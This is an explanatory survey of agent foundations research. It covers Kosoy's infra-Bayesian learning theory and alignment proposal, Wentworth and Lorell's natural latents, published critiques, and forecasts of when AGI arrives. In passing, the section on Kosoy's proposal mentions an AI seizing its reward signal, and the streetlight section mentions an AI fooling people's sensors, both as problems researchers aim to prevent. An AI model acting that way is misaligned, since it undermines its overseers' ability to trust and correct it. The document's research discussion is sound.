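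The agent's estimates come from a simulated prediction market, as in logical induction. Each hypothesis is a bettor with some wealth, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would profit reliably. Its wealth cannot exceed the fixed total, so the odds cannot be badly wrong for long. With a 1% allowance for failure, the bound on the total error is about 12 for a thousand hypotheses and 19 for a million.

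One bettor has the role of betting that rewards will be lower than the market's forecast. Appel and Kosoy need this bettor because an estimate can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too high. If the hypothesis is only that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with it even when the reward is always 0.8.

Kosoy found it encouraging that infra-Bayesianism and logical induction, which both came out of thinking about logical uncertainty, fit together this way. The agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement between Turing and Church, because Appel and Kosoy credit logical induction as one of the inspirations for their algorithm. Their market also doesn't assign probabilities to unproved theorems. Kosoy thinks a fuller account of logical uncertainty will need a theory of metacognition, or how agents reason about their own reasoning.

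### Faster algorithms and a first working agent

Nobody can run Appel and Kosoy's algorithm efficiently on problems of any size, a weakness it shares with logical induction. In October 2026 Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak published the first result that addresses this weakness. They studied linear bandits in which the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball, and an unknown set of linear equations limits which average outcomes each arm can produce.

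Their algorithm keeps a region of average outcomes that it has reason to think possible, which starts very small. It picks the arm with the best worst case in the region and plays it repeatedly. While the region is too small, the algorithm tends to overestimate the guaranteed payoff, so it tries arms that might be good. If the average result falls far enough outside the region, the algorithm enlarges the region and chooses again. Each enlargement multiplies the region's volume, so only a few are necessary, and the rest of the time the agent earns nearly what it expected. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds T, and regret grows roughly as √T, which is close to the best possible.

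Small changes to the problem remove this efficiency. Kosoy and Pathak proved that if the outcomes fill a simplex instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that almost certainly no fast method exists. A simplex is the shape formed by all the possible probabilities of a finite list of outcomes, so this is an ordinary case. The problem also becomes hard if the arms fill a general many-sided solid, or if the equations are slightly more complicated. Planning is usually the hard part, since even an agent that already knows the right hypothesis cannot quickly find its best arm. But they constructed a case in which planning is easy and learning is still hard. NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, and engineers often solve typical ones well enough, but a theorist then has to find the structure that makes those instances easy.

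According to the paper's disclosure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked from the authors' notes and improved their bound from T^(2/3) to √T. The authors had proved the hardness results mostly themselves.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy 2025) studies prediction without rewards. Her example is a program that learns how cars move while assuming nothing about drivers. A parked car may stay where it is or pull away, but it cannot jump ten metres. Each hypothesis is a rule about which outcomes are possible. The learner predicts a set of outcomes, and the prediction counts as correct if the set includes what happened and nothing that the true hypothesis forbids. Kosoy proved that, for any class of such hypotheses, the number of mistakes the best learner makes over N predictions is either bounded, roughly √N, or proportional to N. The proof assumes that the true hypothesis is in the class, but in the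 car example that hypothesis only has to describe what a car can do.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) describes the first infra-Bayesian agent to be implemented and tested as a reinforcement learner. The agent chose between two arms, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other paying 1 with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better arm could also lose the agent 1,000. The agent planned for both risky and non-risky worlds without assigning a probability to either.

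When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that expected only 1% to be risky hit the catastrophe in 65% of runs, with a median regret of about 610. The infra-Bayesian agent hit it in 4% of runs, with a median regret of 9.6. A Bayesian agent with the right expectation matched the infra-Bayesian one exactly. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate expectations. Aryal and colleagues present this difference as a drawback of caution. Their title is accurate for the worst case, but the comparison shows that caution does better than a badly wrong prior, which nobody disputed.

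Aryal and colleagues also tested a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $10 in the closed box and $1 in the visible one. The agent followed the best policy, taking only the closed box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate, but it already knew the payoffs and the accuracy. The implementation handles only a few hypotheses and decisions with no lasting effects, and they acknowledge that its regret still grows in proportion to time.

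### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy wants to use the theory to prove, under clearly stated assumptions, that a method of aligning AI works. One candidate is her proposal Physicalist Superimitation. It rests on infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel (2021) presented as a way for an agent to reason about a world that contains it.

An ordinary learner predicts its own observations. A physicalist agent instead forms hypotheses about physical states, the results of computations, and how the two are related. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform takes such a hypothesis and determines which computations the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a computation if a different result would have required a different physical state. A working calculator meets this condition for the sum on its display, but a painting of one does not. The agent can then locate itself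 by finding where the universe runs the agent's program. Its goals can refer to computations without mentioning atoms, which would avoid Soares and Fallenstein's diamond problem.

If people are also computations that the universe runs, an AI could in principle find them in the same way. Kosoy first called the proposal PreDCA, for precursor detection, classification and assistance. The AI looks for agents that came before it and could have prevented it from existing, such as the people who built it. It picks out its users from among them, infers what they want from the goals their behaviour serves best, and pursues those goals with its own greater abilities. Nobody has to write down human values or reward the AI for seeming to share them. The AI would gain nothing by seizing its reward signal, because its goal refers to its users, not the signal.

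Every step depends on a definition that may fail. The AI needs a criterion that separates its users from other things that influenced its creation, including evolution and animals. It also has to assign definite goals to people whose wishes are confused and inconsistent from day to day. Demski considers this kind of uncertainty a central unsolved problem. Even a correct theorem about Physicalist Superimitation would contain any mistake made in its definition of a user.

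Another researcher worried that very few people understood the assumptions behind "computational superimitation", apparently a later form of the proposal, well enough to question them. He hoped that Kosoy and Appel would not decide on their own that they had solved alignment and build a superintelligence. Kosoy replied that she did hope to build one this way, but only after researchers had developed the theory much further, reduced its assumptions to a simple core, connected them with physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology, and tested them on scaled-down models with tools derived from the theory. She would act without stronger confirmation only if another project was about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause. She supports a worldwide moratorium that would bind her own group, but won't promise to wait for an academic consensus that she thinks will never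 come.

Her reply meets the charge of recklessness better than the charge of obscurity. The checks she describes require outsiders who can follow the mathematics.

### Objections and replies

People have put a lot of effort into making infra-Bayesianism understandable. LessWrong's index of writing on the subject, *Infra-Bayesianism*, lists introductions by at least half a dozen authors and Wentworth's 2023 offer of $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory. It also includes David Matolcsi's "A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism", from February 2023, and his long companion post comparing infra-Bayesianism's performance guarantees with those of classical learning theory.

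That comparison is a fair test of Kosoy's approach, because classical theorists already had a way to deal with a learner whose hypotheses are all false. "Agnostic" learning assumes nothing about the world and guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best strategy in some chosen class. Infra-Bayesianism would add little if such guarantees were easy to obtain, but Kosoy and Pathak argue that they are often out of reach. For plain prediction, agnostic learning is often possible in principle but too slow to compute. For agents whose actions change what happens next, it usually takes an impractical amount of experience. Infra-Bayesian learners can succeed in some of these cases, partly because Kosoy's measure of regret sets an easier target. Her framework therefore has more to offer agents that act in a world they can partly describe than systems that only predict.

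In April 2023 Matolcsi published a second criticism, of the "monotonicity principle". In Kosoy and Appel's original version, a physicalist agent cannot prefer that the universe run fewer computations. If a mind in agony is a computation, the agent could not count a world as worse merely because it also contained that mind. This is an awkward property in an AI that is supposed to adopt human values, since most people would want to prevent the suffering. In April 2025 Marcus Ogren published a version of the theory designed to work without the principle. Kosoy's alignment proposal would need something like Ogren's version, or an argument that people's values can be restated in a form that obeys the principle.

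Others object that infra-Bayesianism repackages imprecise probability, an established field that also represents beliefs as sets of distributions. Isaac Levi and Peter Walley developed it decades ago, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that an agent satisfying reasonable-looking axioms plans for the worst distribution in its set. Kosoy concedes much of this. She has written that a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler already contained the correct update rule in an equivalent form. She considers her main contribution to be joining imprecise probability to reinforcement learning theory, along with the results about predictors and physicalism.

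The concession weakens her claim to originality but strengthens her criticism of MIRI, since she is using tools that others had already made. She has also noted that a 2020 paper on learning in competitive games, though presented as game theory, amounts to a regret bound for infra-Bayesian decision problems. Appel and Kosoy have in turn published their regret bounds in the proceedings of the Conference on Learning Theory, where specialists with no stake in alignment could judge them. Kosoy's recent papers address questions that learning theorists recognise, whereas the 2016 reviewers of MIRI's work mostly had to judge unfamiliar questions posed in an idiosyncratic style.

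The theory's distance from practical systems is a harder objection to answer. Nobody trains neural networks to plan for the worst distribution in a set. One participant in an online discussion reported Kosoy's guess that understanding infra-Bayesianism better would still give useful insight into real systems, if people treat those systems as approximations to it. The participant was unsure, and could easily imagine that the first AI systems to threaten the world would not be very coherent. Critics of agent foundations make the same point about every idealised agent, and Kosoy has no neural network experiment to counter it.

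Unlike Altair, she wants such experiments. In her December 2024 comment, she asked for a research community that combined mathematical theory with empirical work designed to test the theorists' hypotheses, and she said both were necessary. Learning theory makes this easier than formal logic did, because it already concerns data, error rates and running times, which researchers can measure in a trained system. An experiment can show, for example, that a regret bound is too loose to be useful.

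### How far the programme has come

The completed parts mostly concern a single agent with a known list of partial hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy have determined when such an agent can learn, though their bounds are loose. Kosoy and Pathak have found an efficient method for one narrow family of problems and proved that closely related families are hard. The update rule and the definitions of physicalism exist, and Aryal and colleagues have shown that a small agent can use them.

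Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding application to hire a third researcher, lists three current aims. The first is a theory of how learners exploit the fact that the world's regularities are built from simpler ones. She thinks this may explain why deep learning generalises so well, or lead to rival algorithms with stronger guarantees. This part of her programme bears most directly on existing AI. The second aim is a theory of metacognitive agents, which would cover logical uncertainty and self-improvement. The third concerns several agents learning about one another, where the problem of Alice and Bob has no general solution yet. She describes all three as work in progress, and presents Physicalist Superimitation only as a candidate for the eventual proof.

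The second aim has a gap that matters a great deal for safety. The agent that did not know which bits to trust learned by losing a dollar, and the regret theorems also assume that an agent can recover from its mistakes. In Appel and Kosoy's result for tasks with several steps, the agent starts afresh in every episode. Kosoy calls a dangerous and irreversible event a trap, and an agent cannot learn by trial and error to avoid a trap that it can fall into only once. Aryal and colleagues' agent avoided the high-loss arm because they had told it that such an arm might exist. Kosoy still plans to develop a theory of how an agent should act when nobody has told it where the traps are.

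## John Wentworth's case for a theory of abstraction

In December 2024, Kosoy answered a post by John Wentworth, who works on alignment with David Lorell. Wentworth starts by asking which concepts a mind will use to describe the world. People use concepts such as trees, windows and temperatures. If an AI uses different ones, nobody can read its plans or specify a goal in its terms. Wentworth and Lorell expect many different minds in the same world to come to use roughly the same concepts, a claim called the natural abstraction hypothesis. They want a theory of when the hypothesis holds and how to recognise such concepts inside a machine.

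### Why the theory would help whichever plan succeeds

Around the end of each year, Wentworth publishes a post on his plan for alignment. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (Wentworth, 2023) gives the fullest argument. If the plan goes well, researchers first clear up their confusion about agency and abstraction, which makes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, work reliably. They then look through an AI's internal concepts for a good goal and "retarget the search", meaning they rewrite the AI so that its planning aims at that concept.

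Wentworth is open to alternatives to this plan, because the plan that eventually works may be one that nobody has thought of. He therefore looks for problems that would hold up many different plans. Someone who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 could not have known which design would succeed, but quick prototypes and ways to see the electric fields inside a material would have helped with any design. Wentworth thinks that understanding abstraction would similarly help with many alignment plans.

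Interpretability is his main example. One technique finds a simple component of a network's weights that seems to encode a particular fact or relation, and edits it. The edits are unreliable, partly because each component is involved in several unrelated things. Wentworth blames the choice of unit. Researchers choose neurons, or directions in the network's activity, because these are easy to measure, and then treat them as the network's concepts. He argues that the right units depend on the network and the world it was trained on, so researchers have to discover them rather than choose them.

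The same gap appears in work on agents. Someone might want a function that detects whether a physics simulation contains something that copies itself, as a bacterium does. The copies will differ in many atoms, and Wentworth estimates that defining "a copy of another thing" is about 80% of the problem. Demski's tiling theorems avoid this difficulty because they assume the properties to be preserved are already specified, but anyone applying them to a physical machine would have to face it.

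Wentworth accepts that a definition of a human concept will be approximate, but he thinks it must stay approximately right under pressure from a powerful optimiser. His example of a robust definition is mutual information, the standard measure of how much one signal reveals about another. A device whose radio emissions are uncorrelated with its secrets may still leak them, because an adversary can use subtler statistics. If the mutual information between the emissions and the secrets is zero, no adversary can learn anything about the secrets from the emissions.

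Wentworth's claim covers only plans that are not doomed for other reasons, so its force depends on which plans one considers doomed. Someone could try to align an AI without reading its concepts, by rewarding good behaviour and fixing problems as they appear. Wentworth has given this roughly a 10% chance of working. People who put the chance much higher can accept all his claims about interpretability without regarding abstraction as the bottleneck.

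### The streetlight

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) compared most of the field to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In his example, Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows even when it could fool people's sensors. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she has made no progress, and moves to another field. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other, produces some modest results, and stays motivated and funded. Wentworth argued that the field fills with people like Bob over time because funders can easily see whether someone is making progress, but not whether the progress matters for human survival.

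Wentworth also gave a psychological explanation, in which a newcomer who reaches the core of a hard problem sees nowhere to start, turns to an easier version, and justifies the switch afterwards. He blamed recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, and wanted people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, in a community mostly separate from the existing one. He had long hoped that the field would settle on shared methods and speed up. In his yearly post a few days later, he wrote that he had largely given up this hope and now put the chance of a good outcome below 50%.

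In the post, Wentworth assumes that most researchers are working on the wrong problems and explains how this came about. The explanation would hold equally well if the easy problems were the right ones, as he acknowledged, so it is no evidence for the premise. One reviewer later called the post unhelpful on balance. This reviewer thought that much of what it condemns is a sensible preference for solvable problems, and that Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of researchers in the MATS programme. Another reviewer found the account of recruitment and of flinching from hard problems insightful, but thought that people can also do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the whole problem.

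A commenter argued that the theorists may also be choosing problems because they are easy to study, if nothing tests their theorems against real systems. Wentworth answers that ordinary physical systems can test a theory of abstraction. If the concepts really are out in the world, the mathematics should identify the right ones for gases and circuits long before anyone applies it to a superintelligence.

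### What anyone can know about a gas

His standard example is a gas in a box. Whenever two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their velocities grows by some factor. If the factor were ten, an error in the twentieth decimal place would reach the first after nineteen collisions, and a molecule of air collides billions of times a second. Detailed knowledge of the starting positions soon stops helping an observer predict the gas, and only the quantities that collisions leave unchanged remain useful. These are the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box.

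Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, stressed that the observer barely figures in this argument. A person, an alien and a superintelligence would all do best with the same three numbers, because the gas has destroyed everything else they could have known. An observer who knew every starting position perfectly could do better, but no real observer will have that knowledge, and being somewhat smarter helps almost not at all.

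Gases in equilibrium are unusually simple, and no conserved quantity defines a tree or a window. Wentworth and Lorell therefore needed a condition that energy satisfies in a gas and that everyday concepts might also satisfy.

### Natural latents

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations, such as the temperature of a gas when the observations are the motions of its molecules. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, for example two well-separated regions of the gas. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

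- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, neither part gives any further information about the other. In notation, X₁ ⊥ X₂ | Λ, which reads "X₁ is independent of X₂ given Λ".
- **Redundancy:** each part is enough to work out Λ without the other. In notation, Λ ⊥ Λ | X₁ and Λ ⊥ Λ | X₂. A variable can be independent of itself only when nothing about it remains uncertain, so these expressions mean that X₁ alone fixes Λ, and so does X₂.

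Temperature approximately meets both conditions. A thermometer in either region gives nearly the same reading, and once the temperature is known, the details of one region don't help predict the other. Either condition is easy to meet alone. The complete state of the first region trivially mediates between the two, because anyone who knows it has nothing more to learn from that region, but it can't be recovered from the second region. A constant is redundant, because anyone can work it out from either region, but it doesn't explain how the regions are related.

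The central theorem is that any latent Λ that mediates between the parts determines any latent Λ′ that is redundant across them. Mediation means that Λ accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Redundancy means that each part alone determines Λ′, so Λ′ is among the things they have in common, and Λ must determine it too. A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so it is the smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent. Any two natural latents over the same parts therefore carry the same information.

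Wentworth and Lorell then apply this to two minds, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. They may explain those predictions with different latents, provided that each one's latents account for all of the connection between X₁ and X₂. Alice's concept is guaranteed to be computable from Bob's, whichever he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" half follows from the central theorem, because Bob's latent mediates. The "only if" half holds because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice's concept must be computable from each of them alone, which is the redundancy condition.

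Real cases are approximate, so a version that tolerated no error would be useless. Let ε_med be the information, in bits, that the two parts still give about each other once Λ is known. Let ε_red be the uncertainty about Λ′ that can remain after someone has seen only one part. Then the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows Λ is

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Small failures of the conditions therefore cause only a small failure of translation.

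The guarantee is narrower than the natural abstraction hypothesis. If Bob uses the whole of X₁ as his "concept", Alice's can be computed from his even though nothing in his mind corresponds to hers. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts. Many sets of observations have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell argue, as an intuition and not a theorem, that minds will tend to use natural latents where these exist. A system that can pass on only a little information will favour the smallest sufficient summary, and one that must cope with missing inputs will favour information it can recover from any of its inputs.

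### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. The batches are not independent, because 540 heads in the first is a reason to expect about 540 in the second. But someone who already knows that the coin lands heads 54% of the time learns nothing about the second batch from the first, so the bias exactly mediates between the batches.

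A coin's bias is only approximately redundant across batches of flips. For a coin with bias p, the share of heads in 1,000 flips typically misses p by √(p(1−p)/1000), which is about 0.016 for a fair coin. Each batch therefore reveals the bias to within a couple of percentage points, but never exactly. If the bias is rounded to the nearest tenth, almost every batch from a fair coin gives 0.5. However, a coin with a bias of 0.55 will give 0.5 about half the time and 0.6 the other half, and someone told only "0.5" can still learn a little about one batch from the other. More flips allow finer rounding.

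Wentworth and Lorell work out the error for a simpler quantity, whether a batch has more heads or more tails. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, someone who has seen one batch is on average 0.058 bits short of knowing the majority in the other, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair toss. The two majorities nearly always agree because few coins are close to fair. The mediation error is zero, so by the theorem anyone who knows the bias is at most about 0.12 bits short of knowing the majority, and a more careful proof halves this bound. The majority is not a natural latent, because a coin that favours heads might land heads 51% or 99% of the time, and both batches carry information about how often it does.

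The bound also depends on how the observations are grouped, because the proven error grows with the number of parts. Counting every flip as a separate part gives a poor bound, even though the coin is the same.

### The reviews of 2023

Natural latents were partly an answer to criticism of Wentworth's earlier mathematics. Soares reviewed the earlier work in 2023. He had independently developed the same hope at MIRI and wanted Wentworth to get further with it than he had, but he found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming".

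Wentworth's main example was a theorem about the information that survives when someone repeatedly picks one variable from a large collection and redraws it at random in a way consistent with the others. He claimed that this information summarises everything that distant variables have in common. Soares looked for a counterexample and learned that the theorem required infinitely many variables. He then built a case in which the infinite answer was not the limit of the finite ones. He argued that the theorem could not explain the concept of a window, because the world contains only finitely many windows. He compared the theorem unfavourably with physicists' careless equations, which usually work in finite cases and go wrong only at infinity.

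Soares also reported an error in Wentworth's claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents. Wentworth had argued that a market of two people will refuse a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, then refuse the same deal with the roles swapped, and so miss a guaranteed profit. Soares replied that two capable people would accept both deals and settle up between themselves. Wentworth accepted much of this in the conversation, but Soares had to work hard to simplify the claim enough for anyone to see the mistake.

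Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a longer critique that year. They distinguished the hypothesis that many minds learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's particular mathematical description of those abstractions. They also wrote out formal proofs of several of his results, and criticised his progress, his research methods and the relevance of his work to alignment. Soares thought their account was better than his own.

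Wentworth later agreed that his handling of approximation had been the biggest problem with his mathematics, and said that natural latents had basically solved it. The coin example supports him, because it has two finite batches and an explicit error. Soares's doubt about circularity remains. He objected that one cannot define "window" by what can be inferred about one window from all the others without already knowing which things are windows. The 2025 theorem likewise begins with observations already divided into parts. Wentworth and Lorell have since used natural latents to justify particular ways of grouping things, which is the right kind of reply, but they do not claim to have a general account.

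### A proof that failed and its replacement

Redundancy has a looser version, in which one part need not determine Λ, but once that part is known, the other adds no information about Λ (Λ ⊥ X₂ | X₁ and Λ ⊥ X₁ | X₂). Latents that meet this condition are called stochastic, and researchers can test data for them more easily. The stricter kind, called deterministic, can be determined from either part alone and gives a unique answer. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a good stochastic latent exists, a nearly as good deterministic one does too, and offered $500 for a proof.

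In 2025, after working on little else for about four months, they announced their own proof. It bounded the deterministic error at nine times the stochastic error, and they expected it to be the foundation for nearly all their later work on the subject. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes how Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen set out to improve the bound and, after about 20 hours, found a fatal flaw in the proof. One step could increase the error without limit. The theorem about Alice and Bob was unaffected because it uses the strict version throughout.

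Harwood and Gillen could not repair the proof but thought the conjecture was true. When each variable took two values, the worst case they found had a deterministic error 1.82 times the stochastic one, and searches with three values found nothing worse. They guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle the question within a year or two.

Lorell proved the conjecture in 2026 after about a month of work with language models. His proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Another researcher, who had independently formalised the conjecture, confirmed that it proves the right statement. The first version gave a factor of 1,771, which other contributors, also using AI systems, soon reduced to less than 7. One of them found an example in which the factor exceeds 2, so Harwood and Gillen had not found the worst case.

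Lorell declined to write the proof in prose because he thought it was too ugly to show anyone. That limits its value to a theory meant to provide understanding, and he wants a shorter proof that people can follow. A contributor who had spent a lot of computing time on the problem enjoyed working on it but did not consider it particularly important for the wider programme. The episode also supports part of the 2023 criticism of Wentworth's methods, since Wentworth and Lorell had planned to build on a proof that turned out to be wrong. They deserve credit for publishing that proof in enough detail for outsiders to find the flaw.

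### Where the programme stood at the end of 2025

In his 2025 update, Wentworth called natural latents a major foothold on the core problem, and arguably the only rigorous one anyone has. He also listed an earlier result, the "telephone theorem", by which information can travel far through a system only if the system approximately conserves it. Natural latents add the requirement that such information be present in many places at once. They can sometimes justify breaking a summary into components, such as the separate wires and transistors of a circuit.

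Wentworth and Lorell worked mainly on natural latents in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 they shifted to looking for the next way to make progress, a search Wentworth described as wide open. He divided the remaining problems into two groups.

The problems about the world are better understood. Natural latents can identify which quantities belong in a high-level description, but not the laws that connect them. A physicist might learn from the theory to keep track of a gas's energy, volume and number of molecules, but could not derive the equation for its pressure from it. The theory also leaves open how best to represent the information and how to generate a realistic detailed state from a summary. Wentworth wants to know why technical diagrams in so many subjects consist of boxes joined by lines, and whether every good high-level description must take this form.

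One reader suggested that the diagrams reflect the limits of human minds instead of the structure of the world. A diagram explaining why methanol freezes at −98°C and not at −96°C would need a vast number of arrows, so chemists run a simulation instead. This is a serious worry for the hypothesis, because a machine that could follow such a diagram might have no use for the simpler concepts. Another reader thought that approximate rules could explain much of the freezing point if a two-degree error were acceptable.

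The problems about minds concern how patterns in the world end up inside a trained network. Wentworth wants general laws for how this happens, so that researchers could read the world's natural concepts out of a network without knowing them in advance. He expects part of the foundation to be singular learning theory, which studies how the shape of a network's space of possible settings affects what it learns. A commenter objected that the basic theory describes a learner that considers every possible setting at once, whereas real training moves in small steps and may never reach a solution that can't be built up gradually.

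### Whether networks share concepts

The hypothesis makes a testable claim about existing machines. Wentworth and Lorell cite three kinds of evidence for it. Researchers have found many human-readable features inside neural networks. Engineers can often merge parts of different models into one that works. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that different networks are converging on a common internal representation.

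Merging is the weakest of the three, because the merged models are often variants of a single original. Huh and colleagues found something more striking when they tested whether vision models, given pictures, and language models, given the captions, represent the same items as similar. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, though the two kinds of model were trained on different kinds of data. But the match reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

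Other results count against Wentworth's view. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five small language models that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. Only 1–5% of the neurons in one had a counterpart in the others that responded to the same text. Wentworth can reply that neurons are the wrong units, a complaint he already makes about interpretability. But that reply could excuse any negative result unless there is an independent way to identify the right units. Natural latents offer one in principle. A researcher could check whether two parts of the data are independent given some pattern of activity inside a network, and whether either part alone is enough to estimate that pattern.

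Wentworth and Lorell have tried to use the theory on neural networks, with little success. In 2022 Wentworth reported promising results on a small network that draws handwritten digits. From late 2023 they spent three or four months on an image editor that would let users change the natural latents inside a standard image generator, for example to move one person's head. It did not work very well and they learned little from the failure, so Wentworth called the project a pretty major mistake. He later said that it had gone about as well as the earlier experiment but that they had set a higher bar. Several weeks of work on simulating fluids, another possible practical use, produced nothing notable. The theory still has no practical success, but these failures do not refute it, because Wentworth and Lorell deliberately took the quickest route at every turn.

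A critic of the December 2024 post pointed out that nobody in 1600 had an exact concept of temperature, pressure or entropy, although people's brains were much the same as now. Humanity lacked these supposedly natural concepts for more than 99% of its existence. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares minds that already make the same predictions, because people in 1600 could not predict the behaviour of gases. But an AI that predicts some things far better than people do might likewise have concepts that nobody has thought of yet.

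### Human values and the pace of the work

In a comment on the 2025 update, one reader accepted that natural abstractions exist but argued that "love", "humor" and probably "consciousness" depend on how human minds are built, as does what people will come to value as they learn and reflect. An AI that shares people's concept of temperature might therefore not share their concept of love. On this view, researchers would have to aim the AI at something like coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The reader doubted that an AI would form that concept unless someone taught it, or that anyone would know how to make it the AI's goal.

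Another commenter argued against retargeting the search, saying that human values are spread through habits, principles, drives and relationships, with no single place where a goal is written. The commenter thought that a century of neuroscience might let someone make a person work on a mathematics problem for ten minutes, but that making the person devote their whole life to some alien goal would be nearly as hard as building a new mind. The commenter expected the first highly capable AI systems to be just as untidy. Others have noted that people already redirect language models by changing the prompt. One researcher said that if this remained reliable all the way to superintelligence, alignment would have turned out not to be a problem.

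These objections count more against the last part of Wentworth's plan than against the theory. An AI that has to predict people would need some concept of love, whatever it cares about itself. The goal researchers look for need not be human values either, and in 2024 Wentworth and Lorell proposed a notion of corrigibility. Still, the case for working on abstraction first depends on abstraction being the main obstacle. If pointing an AI at a concept is as hard as the commenters think, a complete theory of abstraction would leave much of the problem unsolved.

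The first reader also thought the work was too slow by Wentworth's own standard. In 2024 he and Lorell estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. Wentworth thought this was possible because he believed working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive. The reader saw no sign of such a gain in 2025, and compared the two to philosophers Francis Bacon criticised for leaping from a few examples to the most general principles. The reader recommended starting with the meanings of particular words and generalising slowly.

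The critic of retargeting agreed, and estimated that some 10,000 people in history had contributed at least as much as Wentworth to the understanding of concepts. The critic compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy. The first reader thought the estimate far too high and ranked Wentworth third among all writers on the philosophy of alignment, but doubted that his mathematics would prove useful. Wentworth himself reported that natural latents were not enough and that the next step was unknown, which fits the complaint about pace. He and Lorell intend to keep working on foundational questions even if dangerous AI is close, because they expect human understanding to remain the bottleneck when AI systems do part of the research.

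## Whether there is enough time for the theory

MIRI's leaders doubted that agent foundations would produce significant results before someone built AI more capable than people. That judgement depends on when such AI will arrive and how fast theorists work. It also depends on whether a halt to AI development would give theorists more time, and whether AI that can do mathematics would speed up their work.

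### When forecasters expect the deadline

In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was nine years, or 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, or about 2038, but one researcher answered 52 years and most answered less than ten.

Forecasters in 2026 expect AGI sooner. Metaculus has questions about two kinds of system, each answered by between 1,800 and 1,900 people. The "weakly general" system must pass a typed Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game from limited play. By autumn 2026, the median forecast for it was September 2027, and the middle half of forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029.

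According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI forecasts and risks, the "first general AI system" must be a single system that can pass a Turing test, show skill in robotics, and score highly on both MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and APPS, a set of programming problems. The median forecast for this system was November 2030, with the middle half between March 2028 and October 2036. The median was still April 2033 in a copy of the question that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026. Because the median moved by more than two years within a single year, it is a weak basis for any plan that needs an exact date.

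Both dates fall before the 2032 median of MIRI's own poll, so its researchers were not unusually hasty in 2023. But neither definition describes the system MIRI fears, one that can outwit people. A machine might pass every test and still be unable to replace an engineer, and a dangerous one might have no robotic skill. Metaculus also asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will appear. Adding the median answer, 28 months, to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the "first general" system. The sum is rough because different people answered the questions, but it suggests that the robotics test makes the deadline look later than it is.

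An early date for AGI is a deadline only for someone who expects the first AGI systems to be disastrous unless people have solved alignment. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of human extinction within five years of AGI at 1%. This is weak evidence against MIRI's expectation of disaster, because nobody would be left to reward a forecaster who had correctly predicted extinction.

### Demski and Benson-Tilsen on short timelines

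Agent foundations researchers disagree about when superintelligence will arrive. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a 2025 written debate between Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of "Logical Induction". Demski began with a 50–60% chance that superintelligence, meaning a system that "can do almost anything better than humans can", would arrive by about 2030. Benson-Tilsen put the chance at 0.5–1%.

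Benson-Tilsen argued that general intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas that people do not yet have. Evolution found them through an enormous search that tested organisms over their whole lifetimes. Language models perform well largely because they absorb what people have written, so their performance is weak evidence that engineers have found the same ideas. A child works out what a chair is and then attaches the word to the concept, whereas a language model mostly takes the concept from people who already have it. He compared extrapolating from current models to watching a carriage go from one horse to two, four and eight, and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Since nobody knows how many ideas are missing, he spread his estimate of when general intelligence will arrive over a long period.

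Demski agreed that language models generalise worse than people, but replied that AI companies had twice changed their training methods when the old ones began to yield less improvement. They first trained models to imitate text, then rewarded answers that people preferred, and then rewarded answers that a computer could check, which lets a model improve beyond its human examples. He also thought AI could speed up research without being very original. A professor's idea for an AI system might take several generations of graduate students 30 years to build. If AI reduced that to a few weeks, people could try the ideas that nobody has had the labour to test.

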